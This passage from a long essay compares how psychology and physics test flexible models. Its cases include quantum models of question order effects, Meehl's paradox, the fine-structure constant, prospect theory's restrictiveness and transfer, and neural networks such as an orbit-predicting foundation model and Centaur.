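Another response is to add memory, since people may repeat their answers because they remember them and don't want to look inconsistent. This is very plausible, but Khrennikov and colleagues ask why memory should interfere here and not in the cases where quantum models succeed, and why we would still need quantum theory if such ordinary explanations are available. The memory explanation can also fit any rate of repetition unless someone specifies how quickly memory fades. If someone did, it would make a new prediction, that repetition declines as researchers put more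 unrelated questions in between, until it reaches the rate that the quantum model gives.

### Widening the framework

In *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements*, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015) changed the theory itself. In their "general tension-reduction" model, the state is a point on the surface of a sphere, and a question is an elastic band stretched between two opposite points, "yes" and "no". The point drops onto the band, the band breaks at random, and the piece still holding the point pulls it to one end. If the band is equally likely to break anywhere, the model gives exactly the quantum probabilities. Their model also includes bands that break more easily in some places than in others.

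With uneven bands, they fitted both the Clinton and Gore poll and the Rose and Jackson poll exactly. They describe only one of the model's parameters as free. But each poll supplies six independent numbers, three for each order, and a model can't reproduce all six exactly unless most of its other parameters are also fitted to the data.

An exact fit is also the wrong target for this poll, because the mixed answers missed the QQ equality by far less than chance would typically produce. A model that reproduces the miss is fitting noise. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi had better reasons for their change, since the poll strongly violates other equalities they derived for the simple quantum model, much as it violates Grand Reciprocity. But a model with more dimensions could also avoid those failures, and it would keep the QQ equality.

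The new model no longer requires that equality in general, so it can fit polls that satisfy the equality and polls that violate it, and neither result counts against the model. When a question is repeated, the bands can change after each answer, which allows people to give the same answer always, sometimes or never. The model would therefore fit Busemeyer and Wang's experiment whatever the result. Lakatos's standard is that a change to a theory should predict something new, but this change mostly removes constraints.

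It could still lead to a prediction. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi think quantum probabilities arise as an average over people who each choose in their own way, and that the average can fail to give these probabilities when there are too few people. If so, small or very uniform groups should depart further from the quantum rules than large and varied ones. But they also say that asking two questions in a row can also cause this failure, so they would have to work out the size of each effect before a poll could test the idea.

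In their 2018 paper, Aerts and colleagues write that order effects and repeated answers show only that human judgement involves "a larger class of measurements", not that their approach is incorrect. They also suggest that each predictive success of quantum models confirms the general validity of quantum theory for cognition. No evidence can count against a framework if its failures are treated only as reasons to enlarge it.

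Other researchers have changed only the account of measurement. Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, found that models that use POVMs can violate the QQ equality, although a modeller can in principle turn such a model back into Wang and Busemeyer's by enlarging the context of the questions. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, used quantum instruments, which separate the probability of an answer from how the answer changes a person's beliefs. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) reports that Ozawa and Khrennikov proved such a model can combine order effects, repeated answers and the QQ equality.

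This solves the mathematical problem that Khrennikov and colleagues raised. But all three effects were already known or expected, so combining them is accommodation. The equality also no longer follows from the theory, because the wider theory includes models that violate it, and anyone who wants it to hold has to choose a model in which it does. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) praises the equality because the model has "no free parameter to absorb a fit failure", then recommends quantum instruments as a more refined treatment. That praise is right for Wang and Busemeyer's model but doesn't apply to quantum instruments in general.

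### Yukalov and Sornette's three requirements

Yukalov and Sornette complained that most quantum models of cognition are ad hoc, because researchers choose a puzzling observation, assume interference and fit the parameters to the same observation. They argued that a real explanation requires a general theory that applies to any cognitive phenomenon, specifies when quantum effects can and cannot appear, and makes quantitative predictions about new situations without fitting parameters.

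The QQ equality meets the last requirement very well, and Yukalov and Sornette considered Wang and Busemeyer's paper the most interesting in its journal issue for trying to meet it. The model is less specific about when order effects will occur. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, expect them mainly for unfamiliar combinations of questions, and cite field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 American elections where order effects weakened as election day approached. Anyone who thinks people gradually make up their minds would expect the same. Wang and Busemeyer also concede that for now researchers "can only speculate" about which questions will show the effect.

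Yukalov and Sornette's own theory divides the probability of choosing an option into a classical part and an "attraction factor", which represents feelings and biases. The attraction factors of all the options add up to zero. According to their "quarter law", the average size of these factors, ignoring their signs, is 1/4. For example, if two options each have a classical probability of 50%, people should on average choose one about 75% of the time and the other about 25%.

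They derive the number by assuming that, with no information, every value of the attraction factor from −1 to 1 is equally likely. The density is then 1/2, and the integral of q/2 from 0 to 1 is 1/4. This integral covers only the positive values. The negative values contribute another 1/4, so the average size of the factor is 1/2. The average would be 1/4 if the factor ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, as it does when the classical probability is 50%. When the classical probability is 90%, the factor can only lie between −0.9 and 0.1, and the average is 0.41. The number therefore depends on an assumption about the range, which the general theory does not determine.

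A law with a doubtful derivation can still predict well, as Balmer's formula did. Yukalov and Sornette report that their law agrees very closely with a variety of experiments. It has no parameter to fit, and a large collection of experiments with an average of 0.1 or 0.4 would contradict it. It therefore meets their third requirement better than most of the models they criticise.

The quarter law is harder to test on a single experiment, because it concerns an average and doesn't by itself determine which option people will prefer. It also exempts cases in which all the attraction factors are zero, so researchers have to decide which experiments belong in the average before they see the results. Psychologists became interested in many of the standard paradoxes because the effects were large, so an average over those paradoxes could be too high. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the order of the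 questions moved the two ratings by only 5 and 9 points among people who answered both. Wang and Busemeyer call these shifts interference, but Yukalov and Sornette see no need for quantum notions there. Whether the poll counts against the quarter law depends on which classification one accepts.

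## Whether physics and psychology really judge such models differently

Aerts and Sozzo remark that psychologists distrust a model that fits everything, while physicists welcome one. This is an impression, not a survey result. In 1967, the psychologist Paul Meehl made a more precise comparison. He noticed that better measurement makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics but usually easier in psychology.

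### Meehl's paradox

*Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) begins with how psychologists usually test a theory. The theory implies that one group will score higher than another, for example that girls will do better than boys on an intelligence test. The psychologist tests some of each and checks whether the difference is statistically significant, or larger than chance would be likely to produce if the true averages were equal. A significant difference in the right direction counts as support for the theory.

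But the true averages are almost never equal. Meehl gave the example of two seemingly unrelated variables, how fast schoolchildren name colours and what religion their fathers have. Religion is related to social class, and class is related to vocabulary and to how keen children are to please a teacher. Meehl and David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 assorted variables such as birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking. They found that 91% of the possible pairs were significantly related.

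With enough people, then, a psychologist will nearly always find a significant difference, and the theory only has to predict its direction correctly. Meehl imagined drawing a theory from one urn and an experiment from another. Even if the two were unrelated, the theory would predict the right direction half the time. He compared this to a theory of the weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

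Theories in physics usually predict a value, or at least the shape of a curve, and better measurement narrows the range of results that agree with the prediction.

The next table compares the two kinds of test for a reader who starts out 50% confident in the theory. In the first test, the theory predicts only that one group will score higher. If the theory is true, the difference is 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. If it is false, the groups still differ by 0.1 standard deviations for unrelated reasons, and either group is equally likely to score higher. In the second test, the theory predicts an exact value on a scale from 0 to 100. If the theory is false, the true value could be anywhere on the scale. The theory passes this test if the measured value is within two standard errors of the prediction, and the standard error is 2.5 points with 50 measurements.

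| Measurements (per group in the first test) | Direction: a false theory passes | Confidence after passing | Exact value: a false theory passes | Confidence after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 93% | 10% | 90% |
| 800 | 32% | 76% | 2.5% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 67% | 1% | 99% |

The psychologist with 5,000 people per group has the best data but the weakest argument, because the theory didn't specify how large a difference to expect. With that many people, it would be easy to tell a difference of 0.8 from one of 0.1. The decline with sample size also depends on true theories producing larger differences than false ones. If a true theory also produced a difference of only 0.1, passing would raise the reader's confidence to about 65% however many people took part.

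In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) says he read Meehl's paper many times without noticing this point. His explanation is that physicists try to reject the model they favour, and learn something when it finally fails, while psychologists try to reject the hypothesis that two things are unrelated, which they didn't believe anyway. Still, Gelman would rather see psychologists keep improving models they know to be imperfect than try to build models like those of physics. He regards existing attempts, such as prospect theory's account of how people choose between gambles, as gross oversimplifications that help people think.

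A commenter on Gelman's post objected that physical theories don't predict exact values either, because their predictions depend on measured constants. This is true, and how physicists treat those constants is probably the most important difference between physics and psychology.

### One constant for every experiment

The fine-structure constant, α, is about 1/137 and measures the strength of the electromagnetic interaction. Quantum electrodynamics does not determine its value, so α is a free parameter. But physicists can measure it in one kind of experiment and then use the same value in all the others.

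One method uses the recoil of atoms. When an atom absorbs light from a laser, it recoils at a speed that depends on h/M, where h is Planck's constant and M is the atom's mass. Physicists then calculate α from

α² = (2R/c) × (M/m) × (h/M),

where m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light, and R is the Rydberg constant, which is Bohr's K divided by c. The measurement involves lasers, atomic masses and the spectrum of hydrogen, but not the magnetism of the electron.

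The electron also behaves like a tiny magnet. In its natural unit, the Bohr magneton, quantum electrodynamics gives the strength of this magnet as

1 + 0.5(α/π) − 0.328(α/π)² + 1.181(α/π)³ − …,

with small additions for other particles and forces. To measure it, Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, suspended a single electron in a magnetic field and cooled it to its lowest quantum states. They compared the frequency at which its spin precessed with the frequency at which it circled, a ratio that doesn't depend on the strength of the field. They also worked blind, without reference to earlier measurements or predictions, so they could not steer the result toward the expected answer.

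*Precision Determinations of the Fine-structure Constant* (Wittig, 2026) gives the current values of α from rubidium and caesium recoil experiments. The table shows roughly what each value implies for the electron.

| Method | 1/α | Electron's magnetic moment |
|---|---|---|
| Rubidium recoil | 137.0359992052 | 1.00115965218023 (predicted) |
| Caesium recoil | 137.035999045 | 1.00115965218159 (predicted) |
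| Single electron | (not needed) | 1.00115965218059 (measured) |

Both predictions are within about one part in a trillion of the measured value, but the rubidium prediction misses by 2.3 standard errors and the caesium prediction by 3.8. The two recoil experiments disagree with each other by 5.5 standard errors. Physicists had not explained this disagreement by August 2026, when the *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) included a new measurement intended to address it. Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, blame the measurements of α, not the theory. This is reasonable because the two values of α conflict before anyone uses them to predict the electron's magnetism.

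A modeller who fitted every experiment separately would never have discovered this problem, because the caesium and rubidium experiments would each be fitted perfectly by their own α, with the two values about one part in a billion apart. Physicists require the same α for both, so they have to conclude that something is wrong with at least one of the experiments. They can also calculate α from the electron's magnetic moment, which gives 137.035999163 for 1/α. But then the moment tests the theory only if they compare the result with a value of α from another source.

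Some predictions don't need α. The theory requires the positron, the electron's antiparticle, to have a magnetic moment of exactly the same size as the electron's. Physicists last measured the positron's moment in 1987, and it agrees with the electron's to within two standard errors. *One-Positron Quantum Cyclotron* (Gabrielse, 2026) describes a device that could test this much more strictly.

Research on the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, shows how fixing one disagreement can create another. *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that new calculations seem to have settled a 25-year-old puzzle but clash with other experimental results. Gabrielse and Venanzoni explain that physicists can work out one part of the muon's predicted magnetism from either electron-positron collisions or computer simulations, and the two methods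 disagree. A theorist who adjusts that part to match the muon's measured magnetism must also account for the collision results.

Psychologists rarely have numbers like these. Modellers can't use a student's drift rate for patches of pixels to work out how quickly the same student will recognise words, so they estimate a new one. This is partly because people differ from one another and change with practice, whereas all electrons are identical, so a number measured in one laboratory applies in another.

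### Do physicists fit equations to data?

In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish if they have at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one. They got this number from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had used in 1963 to describe a fluid heated from below. Lorenz's example set the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its ability to conduct heat at 10, and a number describing the shape of the circulating currents at 8/3. With these values, steady circulation becomes unstable when a third quantity, which reflects the heating, reaches 24.74. Subtracting 1 and a starting value of 16 that Losada had chosen, then multiplying by 3/8, gives 2.9013.

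Brown, Sokal and Friedman showed in 2013 that nothing justified applying the Lorenz equations to emotions. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen conceded this but defended mathematical modelling in psychology. They wrote that physicists derive their models "by fitting equations to empirical data". In *Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism* (2014), Brown, Sokal and Friedman replied that physicists derive the vast majority of their models by applying well-tested theories to a particular problem and then simplifying. Lorenz, for example, started from the standard equations of fluid motion and kept only the three most important wave patterns.

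Brown and colleagues are clearly right about Lorenz, but neither side counted any models. Physicists do fit equations to data, as Balmer did with hydrogen, and Weizsäcker's formula for the nucleus has fitted coefficients. A physicist may also derive the form of an equation from theory and fit the numbers in it. It matters more whether those numbers mean anything outside the data used to fit them. Lorenz's 10 and 8/3 describe measurable properties of a fluid and its currents. Fredrickson and Losada used the same numbers in psychology, where the numbers described nothing.

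Hämäläinen and colleagues also wrote that when scientists use a model mainly to help them reason, its fit to data matters less than whether it suits its purpose. Brown and colleagues found this claim astonishing. It makes some sense for a model that only illustrates an idea, but Fredrickson and Losada had presented their ratio as a fact about people.

### The same remedy for Uranus and Mercury

Physicists also have good reason to be wary of flexible explanations. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory searched near the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune less than a degree from it.

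The hypothesis of an unseen planet is flexible, because the planet's mass, distance and position are all free parameters. Le Verrier's calculations accounted for the motion of Uranus, even though they gave Neptune about twice its actual mass and an orbit about a fifth too large. Astronomers were convinced that the planet existed because they could see it.

In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same approach with the unexplained advance of Mercury's orbit, proposing a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, even closer to the sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun, and Le Verrier accepted it as the planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, often during eclipses, but the few who reported seeing it could not persuade the rest. The planet did not exist, and general relativity later explained the advance without it.

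If astronomers had judged Neptune and Vulcan only by how well they explained the known orbits, they would have had no reason to accept one and reject the other. But they did not abandon Newton's theory when they failed to find Vulcan.

Meehl complained of something similar in psychology, where researchers often explain a failed prediction by blaming an assumption about the experiment. They then test that assumption in a new experiment that relies on other doubtful assumptions, and can continue for years without supporting or refuting anything. Vulcan was easier to check because a planet large enough to disturb Mercury should be visible at some point, and astronomers knew where to look.

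### Five hundred explanations for a chance result

In December 2015 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported more photon pairs with a combined energy of about 750 billion electronvolts than they expected. The extra pairs could have come from an unknown particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson. ATLAS estimated that chance alone would produce an excess this large at that energy less than once in a thousand times. But the team had searched a wide range of energies, and the probability of such an excess appearing by chance somewhere in that range was about one in fifty.

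Over the next eight months, theorists wrote roughly 500 papers about what the particle might be. Quantum field theory, the framework they were using, made this fairly easy. A theorist could add a particle with the right mass, then add other heavy particles to make it decay into photons often enough to match the data. In August 2016 both teams reported that the excess had disappeared in a much larger set of data, which meant the models had fitted noise.

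Few physicists thought these fits showed that the particle was real. Particle physicists normally don't announce a discovery until they see an excess that chance would produce only about once in 3.5 million times, and here they waited for more collisions. Still, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has cited the episode as a sign that theorists' standards for new models are too loose. Her criticism seems fair, because a method that can explain a chance result in hundreds of ways puts few limits on its users. The next batch of data, which arrived quickly and which both teams accepted, was physicists' main protection.

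### Can cosmic inflation fit any observation?

Cosmologists have found it harder to settle a similar argument about inflation, because nobody can rerun the early universe. Alan Guth proposed inflation around 1980 as a period when the universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of a second. It would explain why distant parts of the universe look so alike and why space is nearly flat, meaning that the angles of even a vast triangle add up to very close to 180 degrees. It would also have stretched tiny quantum fluctuations into the unevenness from which galaxies later grew. Theorists usually attribute the expansion to a field, and they can choose quite freely how the field's energy varies.

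Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb argued in *Scientific American* in 2017 that this freedom makes inflation untestable. Steinhardt had helped develop the theory in the 1980s. They also objected that in many versions, inflation always continues somewhere and produces endless regions with different properties, so anything that can happen does happen somewhere. Cosmologists need a rule for counting the regions to say which observations are probable, and they have not agreed on one.

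Guth, David Kaiser, Andrei Linde and Yasunori Nomura wrote a reply, which 29 other scientists also signed. They said that inflation is a class of models, that observations have already excluded some of them, and that the simpler ones had correctly predicted a flat universe and the general pattern of its fluctuations. They added that a theory can be testable even if its predictions depend on its parameters. The Standard Model of particle physics, for example, has at least 19 parameters that physicists must determine from experiments.

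Predicting flatness counts in favor of the simple models, since much of the evidence in the 1990s pointed the other way. But some theorists responded to that evidence by building inflation models in which space is curved, so the framework could have survived either result. The comparison with the Standard Model also overlooks that physicists can measure α with rubidium atoms and use it to predict the magnetism of an electron, while cosmologists can't test the energy curve of the inflation field in another experiment. They have to infer it from the few features of the early universe that they can measure.

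Individual models of cosmic inflation do fail. Jérôme Martin and colleagues compared 193 of them with data that the Planck satellite team released in 2013. Using a Bayesian method that penalises flexibility, they found very strong evidence against 34% of the models and favoured 26%. In 2021 the BICEP/Keck team at the South Pole set an upper limit on gravitational waves from the early universe that was lower than several more models predict, including one of the simplest.

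In 2025, measurements from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope, combined with other data, were harder to reconcile with some of the models that had fit earlier data best. Theorists soon modified the models to fit the new results, while other cosmologists suspected that the combined data sets were inconsistent. The broader dispute remains open. Detecting gravitational waves from inflation could rule out many models at once, but if astronomers keep finding none, supporters can turn to models in which the waves are too weak to detect.

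### Theories that only loosely imply their tests

Many psychological theories can accommodate any result, even without free parameters. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, attribute this to a weak logical link between the theories and the experiments meant to test them. Their example is a theory that abstract ideas are grounded in bodily sensations, so that physical experiences can affect people's judgements. Researchers had reported that people became more open to new experiences after turning rolls of kitchen paper clockwise, and that they rated a stranger as warmer after holding hot coffee. Neither effect appeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

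These failures do little damage to the theory, because it implies only that some effects of this kind exist. Oberauer and Lewandowsky compare such a loose theory with a strict one that implies the specific effect being tested. They assume that each theory has a 50% chance of being true before the test, and that an effect is five times as likely to exist if the theory is true. For the loose theory, any particular effect has a 10% chance of existing if the theory is true and 2% if it is false. For the strict theory, the chances are 100% and 20%. Experiments detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report an effect in 5% of cases where none exists.

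| | Loose theory | Strict theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reported effect is real | 51% | 96% |
| Confidence in the theory after a positive result | 66% | 80% |
| Confidence in the theory after a negative result | 48% | 20% |

A success can raise confidence in the loose theory a fair amount, but a failure barely lowers it. Oberauer and Lewandowsky do not condemn this kind of research, and point out that astronomers look for planets around other stars in much the same way. The mistake is to test many possible effects once each and judge every result by the standards of a strict test.

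They recommend writing theories as mathematical or computer models, so that predictions follow whether or not the theorist likes them. In SIMPLE, one such model of memory, a longer delay between learning something and recalling it necessarily makes recall less likely. Lewandowsky and others have found evidence against this prediction. The same evidence would hardly have counted against a loosely stated theory.

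According to Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio reject both the word "crisis" and the priority given to testing. They think psychologists are too interested in effects and too little interested in understanding, and that a theory should first offer a plausible explanation. On this view, even a precise, successful prediction about kitchen rolls might explain very little about how people think, much as Balmer's formula explained little about hydrogen.

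Oude Maatman doubts that formal models will solve the problem, though most writers in this debate recommend them, because writing a weak theory as equations does not make it stronger. Stress researchers, for instance, have to decide whether "stress" means a state of the body or a feeling before they can tell whether levels of the hormone cortisol measure it. If they leave this vague, they can blame the measurement whenever a prediction fails, however exact the equations are. Agreeing on better standards may also be hard. The blog post *Taking theory more seriously in psychological science* describes a workshop on what makes a good theory, which van Rooij helped to organise, where participants found it hard even to define one.

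### The science or the maturity of its theories?

Meehl (1990) later described the paradox as a difference between strong theories, which predict numbers, and weak ones, which predict only a direction or an association. He still considered strong theories typical of physics and weak ones typical of psychology, but both sciences have both kinds. In psychology, Ratcliff tested the diffusion model in the way Meehl attributed to physicists, since more trials made the test stricter. Larger surveys likewise give a stricter test of the QQ equality, which predicts a difference of exactly zero. In physics, theorists who wanted to explain the 750 GeV excess could choose a particle's properties to match the data.

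Most of the contrast therefore seems to come from how mature particular theories are. Physicists are impressed when quantum electrodynamics fits the electron's magnetic moment because they already have the fine-structure constant, α, from another experiment. They were much less impressed by models of an unconfirmed particle.

The rest of the contrast comes from what the two fields study. Brown and colleagues accept that psychologists study something vastly more complex than other scientists do, and they doubt that anyone will soon have a quantitative model of individual behaviour reliable enough to guide therapy or public policy. Gelman similarly does not expect models like those of physics, because too much goes on in a person's head. This complexity makes it hard to find constants that apply to everyone, but psychologists can sometimes make an exact prediction without them, as Wang and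 Busemeyer did with the QQ equality.

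## Whether models derived from theory predict new situations better

Balmer's formula predicted new hydrogen lines but could not predict those of oxygen. If a theory's prescription for building models is useful, models built with it should predict new situations better than Balmer's formula did.

Researchers in economics, physics and psychology have tested whether theory helps a model predict new situations, usually by comparing a model with some theoretical structure to a flexible machine-learning model with almost none. Their results depend heavily on how much the new cases differed from the data used to fit the models.

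### How much prospect theory rules out

Economists who study risk often ask people for a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that they would value as much as a gamble. A 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, but many people value it more highly. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed, explains this by saying that people misjudge probabilities. In a common version, the value of z dollars is z^α, and a probability p has the weight

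w(p) = ηp^γ / (ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If α and η are 1 and γ is 0.5, a 10% chance has a weight of 25%, so the gamble is worth $25. A 90% chance has a weight of only 75%.

In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, the economists Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang tested prospect theory on 25 gambles from an earlier experiment. They measured its completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that the model achieves. The naive rule, that people value each gamble at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 98.32. Because people gave different answers to the same gamble, the lowest achievable error was 61.87 rather than zero. Prospect theory's error was 63.75, so its completeness was (98.32 − 63.75)/(98.32 − 61.87), or 95%.

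Their other measure, restrictiveness, shows whether the model would have fitted almost any data. A computer generates random sets of answers that meet sensible conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. It then fits the model to each set and divides the model's remaining error by the naive rule's error. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. If the naive rule's errors on three sets are 20, 30 and 40, and the model's are 2, 15 and 12, the ratios are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the restrictiveness is 0.3. A model that fits every set exactly scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive rule scores 1.

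Ratcliff had also fitted a model to invented data, but he drew his patterns by hand. Using random patterns makes it harder for a researcher to favour a model. With 100 invented data sets, the three-parameter version of prospect theory scored only 0.29. The table compares it with simpler versions.

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ and η | 95% | 0.29 |
| γ and η | 91% | 0.49 |
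| α and γ | 84% | 0.43 |
| α only | 18% | 0.81 |

Fixing α at 1 lowers the model's completeness by four points but makes it much more restrictive, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff. Letting only α vary gives expected utility theory, in which people judge probabilities correctly but may value each extra dollar less than the last. That model is also restrictive, but it rules out most of what people actually do.

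*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) applied the same measures to AI systems. A language model that predicted certainty equivalents directly was about as complete as an AI agent that wrote and ran its own code, but the agent could fit many more invented patterns. A two-parameter version of prospect theory was nearly as complete as either and substantially more restrictive.

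These completeness figures describe new answers to the same kinds of gamble. They say nothing about how a fitted model would do elsewhere.

### Moving a model to new gambles

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with three imaginary experiments. In one, people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. An economist can fit expected utility theory to this answer by setting its parameter α to 0.576. A decision tree, a simple machine-learning model that sorts cases into groups and predicts one value for each group, just learns to predict $3.

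In another experiment, people value the same gamble at $4. Both models predict $3, which is $1 too low. In the last experiment, the gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts about $10.90. The tree still predicts $3, less than the smallest possible prize, because it has no rule that connects one gamble with another.

Andrews and colleagues then compared real models on data from 44 groups of people, taken from 14 papers. When they fitted and tested the models within the same group, two machine-learning methods beat both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was only 6% larger than that of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

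Next they fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the target group, so a ratio of 1 means that the model predicted the target group as well as the best model fitted to it. Nine tenths of the ratios were between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred about as well as prospect theory, but its worst predictions were much worse.

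Greater flexibility cannot fully explain why the machine-learning methods transferred worse, because prospect theory is also quite flexible on gambles like these. Andrews and colleagues found a better clue in 30 of the groups, which came from a study of 30 countries where people had valued almost the same gambles. Among these groups, the transfer errors of the theories and the machine-learning methods were indistinguishable. The theories had no advantage in predicting new people, only in predicting new gambles, where their formulas specify how the value should change with the prizes and probabilities.

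The advantage also shrank when the models were trained on three groups instead of one, presumably because the forest's training data then covered a wider range of gambles, so fewer of the test cases were really new.

### The same formula with the wrong numbers

Andrews and colleagues still fitted the theories to one group before applying them to another. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) set a harder test by taking the parameter values from earlier studies. Einsiedler had a computer draw values from the range that researchers consider plausible, then measured how complete the resulting predictions were on average. The naive rule here was to guess the midpoint between the two prizes.

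For gambles over gains, prospect theory was 97% complete when fitted to the data and 64% complete with parameter values from earlier studies. Expected utility was 62% complete when fitted and 52% complete with the earlier values. Economists who knew only the earlier studies could therefore have predicted a good part of the results.

The results for gambles over losses were very different. Prospect theory fitted these even better, at 98%, but with parameter values from the literature, both it and expected utility did worse than guessing the midpoint. Fitting the loss data required an α of about 1.4, mainly because of the two gambles with the largest stakes, and based on the literature, values above that had only about a 2% chance. Averaged over gains and losses, prospect theory did worse than a rule with no parameters, that people value each gamble at its average payout.

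In this case, the form of the theory carried over to losses, but its parameter values did not. By contrast, the value of the fine-structure constant measured in one experiment can be used in others. Einsiedler better predicted how widely people's answers would vary for losses by using parameter values fitted to loss gambles in two other experiments, but those values still came from the same kind of gamble.

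A correct formula can also fail when researchers estimate its coefficients too freely. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) compares models of how ships' emissions depend on speed and other factors. Models that kept the engineering formula but estimated its coefficients from the data missed most of the effect of speed when applied to a hypothetical policy, as did pure machine-learning models.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) started from the internal state of a very flexible network that makes predictions from tables of data. The study used the choices of 800 people to estimate a single scale of utility, a measure of how much they valued each option, for 26 tasks. Its strictest test estimated the scale without any results from one domain, then predicted that domain for other people. The study reports that the scale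 carried over. If so, a flexible model can contain a structure that nobody put there and that works in more than one domain.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

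Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. On solar systems it had not seen, the network explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. The same simulation had produced all the solar systems, so this tested the network on new data from the same source.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on a different task to see how it generalised. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of these quantities. A network that relied on them should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

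They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied.

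The researchers ran the search on five separate samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When they repeated the search with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

The comparison was not entirely fair. The network received only positions, and the force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. Some of the information needed to calculate the force may therefore have been hard to recover from the orbits. But this does not easily explain why distance does not appear in three of the formulas, since it can be calculated from the positions.

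Networks trained on the board game Othello suggest how such a model can predict well without the underlying structure. Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had kept enough information for the task it was trained on but lost some that other tasks would need.

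Vafa and colleagues point out that a network can recover the law of gravity with some help from theory. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbits, and recovered the law of gravity from the result. The laws of motion narrowed the possibilities, and the flexible part of the model was fitted to the orbits. This is closer to what Newton did, since he also used the laws of motion to work out gravity from the planets' paths.

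### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists have no equivalent of Newton's law to look for, so their argument over flexible models has been harder to settle. The argument is about Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) describe in *Centaur*. They made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Because the experiments were written out in ordinary English, researchers can give Centaur any new task they can describe in words.

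Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. The training data included these experiments, so Binz and colleagues also tried three that it did not include. One made a small change, putting a familiar task into a different story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another added a third option to a task that Centaur had seen only with two. The last differed more from the training data than the first did, because it used questions about logical reasoning, a subject missing from that data. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original Llama in all three.

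*Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, a response by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and several colleagues, reported that Centaur could repeat back 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven, and that it would produce reaction times of one millisecond when asked to. Any reasonable theory of human memory would rule out the first result, and the speed of nerve signals would rule out the second. Centaur rules out neither, so its success in 160 experiments is a poor guide to how it will behave in a different kind of experiment.

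Other critics dispute that prediction could lead to a theory at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and so is a step towards a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the assumption that a model that reproduces people's behaviour must in some way work as their minds do. Vafa and colleagues' network is a good reason to doubt that assumption, since it reproduced the planets' behaviour through a different mechanism from the one that moves them.

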